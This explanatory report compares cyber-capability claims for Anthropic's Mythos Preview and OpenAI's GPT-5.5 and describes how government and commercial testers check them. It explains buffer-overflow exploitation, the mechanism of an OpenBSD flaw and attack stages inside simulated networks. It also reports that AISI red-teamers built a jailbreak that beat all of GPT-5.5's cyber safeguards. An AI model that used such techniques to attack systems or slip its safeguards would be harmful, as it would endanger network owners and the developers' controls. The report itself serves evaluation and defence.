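# How rival AI developers' cyber-capability claims are made, compared and checked by third parties

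## The developers, the models and the bodies that test them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, publish some of the results, and use them in deciding who may have access to the model. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company would give only to chosen organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 23 April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) announced the release of a competing model to paying customers. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results that put GPT-5.5 close behind Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind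 Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Outsiders have trouble weighing announcements like these because a developer picks its own tests and runs them on a model that few others can use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that most evaluations of Mythos rely primarily on what the developer reports. This is why there is interest in third parties who can check developers' claims.

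### What a model does when it hacks

A large language model reads and writes text, and it cannot interact with a network on its own. Testers therefore put it inside a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a real computer and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command, and this repeats until it reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of budget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), for example, describes a test in which each model started with a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system with security tools already installed. Each model had a connection to the target network but no login for it.

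The model then works much like a human intruder. It may first scan the network to list the machines and the programs that answer on each. If one machine is an outdated file server with a known flaw, the model writes or adapts a short program to exploit it, gains a limited account on that machine and searches the disk for saved passwords. One of those passwords may give it access to a second machine, and so on, until the model holds the account that administers the whole network. Security professionals call the first stage reconnaissance and the moves from one machine to the next lateral movement. Much of this requires no software flaw, since a reused password or a careless setting often works just as well.

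Many of the individual steps are easy for a competent professional, but a model has trouble completing them in sequence. IAPS notes that in long operations, earlier models lost track of what they were doing and went back to approaches that had already failed.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error.

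Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user name, then copies in any name it receives without checking the length. A 200-byte name fills that space and spills into the memory beyond it. That memory may hold a return address, the location the processor goes back to when the copying routine finishes. If the spilled bytes are random, the address becomes nonsense and the program crashes. Someone can discover this vulnerability by reading the code and noticing the missing length check, or by feeding the program longer and longer names until it crashes and then working out why.

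The exploit takes more work. In the simplest layout on a 64-bit machine, the 64 reserved bytes are followed by 8 bytes of bookkeeping and then the return address, so bytes 73 to 80 of the name overwrite that address. An attacker who fills those eight bytes with a chosen address controls what the processor does next. Modern systems make this much harder. They shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts, so the attacker does not know which address to write, and they block code from running in memory meant for data. The attacker may need a second flaw, one that leaks an address, to make the first one usable. IAPS estimates that a sophisticated exploit can take a human expert days or weeks.

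An attack of this kind requires both finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. Without an exploit, an attacker can often do no more with a flaw than crash the program, and skill at writing exploits is useless without a flaw to apply it to. The same attacker need not do both. When a program's maintainers publish a patch, or correction to its code, they also show everyone where the flaw was, and anyone can then attack machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Many machines stay unpatched for weeks or months, and some for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so the attacker has to find it or buy it, and the defender has no patch to install.

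Defenders, by contrast, can repair a flaw without exploiting it, so they gain most from discovery, although a working exploit does prove that a suspected flaw is real. A bare claim that a model has become better at hacking therefore leaves out the important distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit development as one of the primary reasons for withholding Mythos Preview from general release.

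### The developers and their ways of releasing a model

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its most capable line in 2026 is named Mythos and Fable, followed by the older Opus line. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. The relevant ones here, from oldest to newest, are GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, and Google was also among the companies that received Mythos Preview for defensive work. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

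General release means offering a model to any customer, usually with safeguards. Restricted release means giving it only to chosen organisations. Safeguards are meant to stop harmful use by training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with filters, and checking who holds the account. The filters are usually classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and block the main model from responding. A prompt or technique that gets around them is a jailbreak. Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling how the model is run, so, as The Decoder points out, monitoring, classifiers and user limits cannot reliably carry over to open-weight models.

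One model can have both kinds of release at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, including those about cybersecurity, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted. A statement about what "the model" can do may therefore be true of only one of the products. Testers measuring the limit of a model's ability generally want the safeguards off.

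Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and since 6 October 2026 Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access. Developers can also widen a release in steps. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, in the following days, to ordinary paying customers.

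Developers normally publish a system card with each major release, a long document that reports how they tested the model and what they found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers the company's own safety evaluations and its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model cause harm. Technical posts may go into more detail on a single subject. One example is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

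System cards often refer to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger protections. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". GPT-6 Astra later became the first model OpenAI placed at "Critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

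### Who checks

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on defending their networks.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI also reports on foreign models, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Commerce Department has powers that a testing body lacks, and in June 2026 it put two Anthropic models under export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented.

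Commercial testers do similar work. Irregular builds simulated attacks and runs models against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published scores on one of its benchmarks. Irregular also publishes reports under its own name, such as *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). XBOW, a cybersecurity company that had access to Mythos Preview, compares models on its own test of attacks against websites.

Two non-profits provide context. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, mainly in software engineering, measured by the time a human expert would need. Epoch AI combines scores published by others to place models on one scale, even when no single test covered them all.

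When a model reports a flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, or in Mozilla's Firefox browser, the software's maintainers have to decide whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Testers mostly do not see this work. The maintainers know their own code very well, but they cannot easily say how the same model would do on other software.

### What a test consists of

AISI uses two main test formats. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which makes scoring simple. AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even the hardest of these tasks test single skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's ranges don't test whether a model can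 break into the network, because they start after the intruder has gained access.

Every score also depends on a token budget, the cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a fragment of text, typically a little shorter than a word.) A model that fails under a low cap may succeed under a higher one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the cap is 2.5 million tokens for the short tasks and up to 100 million for the ranges. The scaffold also affects scores. AISI deliberately uses a simple one for its short tasks, which makes results comparable over time but understates what a determined user could get out of the model.

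The model under test can also change. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. Several checkpoints may share a public name, so two different scores reported under that name can both be correct. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview in April and a newer one in May, and that the newer one did better.

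AISI and CAISI sometimes test models together, and AISI lists a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 among its July publications. Attention moved to OpenAI's Astra models later that summer and in the autumn. The dates of the main events are below. The date for the end of the export controls comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
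| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release | Anthropic |
| Between 7 and 20 April | AISI publishes its first evaluation of Mythos Preview | AISI |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT and Codex users; access for software developers follows on 24 April | OpenAI |
| 30 April | AISI publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.5 | Axios |
| 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Shah |
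| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 (general release) and Claude Mythos 5 (restricted release) | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Mayer Brown |
| 26 June | The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces the end of the controls; Fable 5 returns on 1 July | Anthropic |
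| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 | AISI |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity | Axios |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations | NeuralTrust |
| 1 December | AISI publishes results for GPT-6.2 Astra and two older OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range | Help Net Security |

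## How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5

A draft blog post about Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic announced the model. The leak resulted from human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a coming wave of models whose attacks would far outpace defenders. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review before that date, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems.

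### What Anthropic claimed

In its 7 April announcement, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic called this a "leap" over its earlier models. It had not trained the model specifically to hack, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the new ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

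The announcement gave three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

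Carlini and colleagues explain the OpenBSD flaw in enough detail for other experts to check it. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could report a range that started about two billion bytes away from the real data. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and at that distance the result overflows and has the wrong sign. The system then treated that starting point as both before the gap and after the last byte received. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the now-empty list, and crashed.

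Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and this was the most serious flaw it found there. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

An attacker can use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine, which is less serious than taking it over, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. These two examples are evidence of skill at finding flaws, but only the Linux example shows exploit development.

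An experiment with Firefox gives more direct evidence on exploits. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed, and asked them to write working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The system card says the benchmark consisted of 250 attempts, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 72%.

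According to the system card, this was also much easier than attacking a real user, because the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes represent far fewer than 181 different ways into Firefox. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could use four distinct flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues separately describe a browser exploit in which the model combined four vulnerabilities and did escape the sandbox.

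In another internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Standard benchmarks were less informative. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 capture-the-flag tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set, on all ten tries, so that test can no longer measure improvement. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a short description, it scored 0.83 against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. The system card also reports that, in outside testing, an early version could not complete a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

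### What Anthropic held back

Most of the evidence stayed private because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing them would have given attackers a list of targets. Carlini and colleagues concede that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify".

Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes for some of the unpatched flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone with the document can recalculate the string, but nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic promised to release the documents behind the hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to those responsible for the software. Once a document is released, anyone can confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Until then, the hash is evidence only that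 some document exists, and outsiders can't use it to check whether the flaw is real or serious.

The figure of "thousands" is also partly a projection. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if this rate of agreement held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But the company sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the reviewed reports may not be representative of the rest.

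### Project Glasswing

In the system card, Anthropic says it decided against general release largely because of the model's hacking skills, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but worry that attackers could gain the advantage before then if developers release models carelessly. Anthropic gave defenders early access so that they could repair the most important software before other models caught up.

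Anthropic tested the model internally and with an even smaller outside group before choosing this plan. "The feedback was overwhelmingly clear to us," Logan Graham, a member of the Anthropic team that tested the model, told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, not because a written rule required it. In a footnote to the system card, the company says the restriction does not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold to check the decision against.

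The project's launch partners, besides Anthropic, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

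When Anthropic later expanded the project, it looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's terms limited the partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work, and its classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block anything. The system card sorts requests into prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk uses with some legitimate purpose, such as exploit development; and everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in a future general release. It did not consider those safeguards ready in April and meant to refine them on a less dangerous Opus model first.

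### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI had begun its own programme for defenders two months before Anthropic's announcement, publishing *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme is meant to apply fewer safeguards to people who prove their identity, because safeguards inevitably obstruct some legitimate security work. Software developer and blogger Willison (2026) says individuals do this with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes.

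On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could, for example, help analyse a compiled program for flaws or malicious behaviour without its source code.

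In the same post, OpenAI argued for broad access, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, instead of case-by-case choices, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

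OpenAI nevertheless first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might not allow arrangements where it keeps no record of a customer's use, because it would then have little idea what the customer was doing.

In the post, OpenAI judged its existing safeguards sufficient for broad release of its current models and expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful models coming soon. Anthropic had just concluded that its own safeguards were not sufficient for broad release of its new model, Mythos Preview.

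### The general release of GPT-5.5

Nine days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with the same "High" cybersecurity rating as GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a "Critical" rating covers a model that can find zero-days and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview is much like the first half of that definition, but OpenAI's framework applies only to OpenAI's models.

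To test whether GPT-5.5 reached the Critical level, OpenAI gave it large amounts of computing power and set it to work on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model researched for days at a time and found credible memory errors, some of which gave it partial control over a program, but it did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgement about exploit development, such as knowing which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into control of the program.

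Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's largest improvement in this skill. These documents alone are not enough to rank the two models, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against software in its standard configuration, while Anthropic's Firefox benchmark left out the sandbox and gave the model the flaws.

GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. One success in 16 tries counted as a pass, so the result shows what the model can do at its best but little about how reliably it can do it. Outside testers also found progress, to varying degrees. The average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's experts, who worked with the model directly, saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card also drew on AISI's tests.

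OpenAI relied on several safeguards to make general release acceptable. It trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. A fast classifier detects conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model rates how dangerous each answer is and blocks the most dangerous ones. For people outside Trusted Access for Cyber, this system also blocks large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the chaining of several exploits. OpenAI can also review, restrict or ban accounts with suspicious activity.

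These protections had a known weakness shortly before release. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final setup worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside red-teamers had found and verified. That is encouraging, but OpenAI went ahead with the general release without AISI's confirmation that the weakness was fixed.

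OpenAI could still release a model rated "High" to the public, and it soon applied the rating more widely. On 5 May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rated an Instant model "High" for the first time.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and the limits of openness

On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

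OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live attack and tests it on the practice server. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, may legitimately need that last step.

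| Model and date of release (2026) | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Glasswing's launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Cybersecurity work only; monitoring without automatic blocking |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals; stronger identity checks |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users, then software developers | Refusals, automatic blocking and account review |
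| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for defensive work; blocks on credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals; stronger verification, account controls and misuse monitoring |

Both companies reserved their most permissive versions for defenders they had vetted, so it is too simple to call Anthropic's approach closed and OpenAI's open. OpenAI also sold the public a model with nearly the same underlying ability as its restricted one and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse, whereas Anthropic offered the public no version of Mythos Preview.

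Each choice has a drawback. Someone who gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards gains much of what GPT-5.5-Cyber offers, whereas an outsider in April had no public version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak. But a small company's security team could buy GPT-5.5 or apply for Trusted Access, and had little chance of joining Glasswing. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme.

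### Altman's criticism and the precedent of GPT-2

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive criticized Anthropic's approach on the Core Memory podcast. Altman said some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. He granted that some of their reasons are real and that "there are going to be legitimate safety concerns". But for people who want control because they consider themselves the trustworthy ones, he said, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers they choose.

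Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and the comparison is unfair in one respect, because the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit for participants, who would have to pay only after using it up. His complaint about hand-picked customers is stronger, since Anthropic did choose who got access. It also applies in part to OpenAI, which chose the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neowin adds that there was no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims. That was true of its claims about most of the unpatched flaws, but AISI tested the model in April.

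OpenAI had also once held back a model. When it announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers that caution reasonable for its time, even though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He sees a stronger case for restricting Mythos Preview because Anthropic could point to a specific danger, while OpenAI was guarding against unknown effects. Anthropic also held back for less time than OpenAI had, making a model of the same class generally available after two months. That model had classifiers to limit its use for hacking, whereas anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could run it without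 such controls.

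## How the UK institute tested both models and what it found

Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before release, so the institute could run the same tests on the two models when almost nobody outside the companies could use both. Its three posts on the results, published on 13 April, 30 April and 13 May 2026, became the main public evidence on whether OpenAI had caught up.

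### The short tasks

AISI's suite held 95 capture-the-flag tasks when it tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest tier, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst who knows little about security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the apprentice tier at roughly one to three years of work in cybersecurity, the practitioner tier at three to ten, and the expert tier at more than ten. The security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak Security helped build the harder tasks, which include taking apart a compiled program to learn how it works, writing an exploit for a memory error, breaking weak encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

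*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI runs these tasks. The model makes five separate attempts at each task. When it submits a flag, it learns only whether the flag is right, and it can keep trying after a wrong answer. A long attempt generates more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary that the model writes. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the flag before it reaches the token cap, which in April was 50 million tokens for practitioner and expert tasks and 2.5 million for the easier ones.

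AISI allows internet access in its cyber tests and runs the models with the developers' cyber filters switched off. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied one checkpoint that represented the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. The scores therefore measure what a model can do with few restrictions, which is more than an ordinary ChatGPT customer would get from it.

AISI's usual score for a tier is the average success rate per attempt. An attacker who can try a task several times will do better than that average. In an early round of AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of its attempts at expert tasks but solved 90.5% of those tasks at least once in five tries, according to OpenAI's system card.

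### The simulated networks

AISI had two cyber ranges in the spring of 2026. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network with no login, on a machine with Kali Linux and additional hacking tools, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI breaks the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. It estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

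The network has weaknesses that real companies often have, such as unpatched software, careless settings and reused passwords. The model has to find them and combine them in the right order. At one point it must reverse-engineer a program before it can go further.

AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reports how many attempts reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average.

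If each of the 32 steps succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing them all would be about 27% (0.96³²). At 98.4% per step, it would be about 60%. This is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry one. Still, a model can double its number of completed attacks by becoming only slightly more reliable at each step.

The other range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The model has to get through ordinary office computers before it can reach the controls, so a failure in that first part is not evidence about its ability to attack the machinery.

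### Time horizons

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. To set task lengths, it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and measures how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

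The standard way to summarise this is a logistic curve. If an expert needs time *t* for a task, the model's probability of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here *a* is larger for a model that does better overall, and *b* sets how quickly success falls with length. AISI reports the length at which this probability equals 80%. An 80% probability means odds of four to one, so at that length a − b·log₂ t equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Solving for *t* gives a horizon of 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

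For example, suppose a model has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles (so *b* is about 0.69). Its odds are then two to one on a one-hour task and four to one (80%) on a half-hour task. This model has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI calls its version a penalised logistic fit. The penalty discourages extreme values of *a* and *b*, which a few unusual results could otherwise produce. Using this method, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in AISI's suite.

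To measure progress, AISI plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the older rate and about 94 minutes at the newer one.

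The newer estimate comes from only a few models, but when AISI left out any one of them, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than this trend predicted, but it is hard to determine how much better because the suite had too few long tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, AISI needs long tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it had almost none. It could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

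The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, even with 50 million tokens, yet it almost never failed the six longest tasks, so most of its failures must have been on tasks an expert could finish in less than eight hours. A 12-hour horizon would not mean that a model can do every task that takes a professional 12 hours.

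### The April results

On 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck on the ordinary computers. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

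AISI's results for GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% (±8.0 points) of its attempts at expert tasks, compared with 68.6% (±8.7 points) for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 99% on practitioner tasks, so only the expert tasks could still distinguish the best models. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and both averaged about 22 steps. It failed Cooling Tower in the same part as Mythos Preview. The same report covered AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

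AISI's own summary was cautious, describing GPT-5.5 as "one of the strongest models we have tested" and the second to complete one of its ranges. Others went further. Axios noted that Anthropic had expected to be six to 18 months ahead of any other company, and wrote that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary, or that a shortage of computing power might be the real reason for the restricted release. The security expert Schneier (2026) called the two models comparable in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* and pointed out that anyone could use OpenAI's.

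Schneier's title claims more than AISI had tested. The Last Ones mainly tests whether a model can exploit common weaknesses and sustain a long attack. The short tasks require a model to find flaws, but in small, purpose-built targets. Anthropic's central claim was about zero-days in large, mature programs, and even identical scores on AISI's tests would not have shown that GPT-5.5 could find those too.

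### Scores that changed between reports

Some of AISI's figures for the same model name changed within weeks.

| Report (2026) | Model | Success on expert tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 13 April | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | Not completed |
| AISI, 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
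| AISI, 30 April | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| AISI, 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | No new figure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, 13 May | GPT-5.5 | No new figure | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

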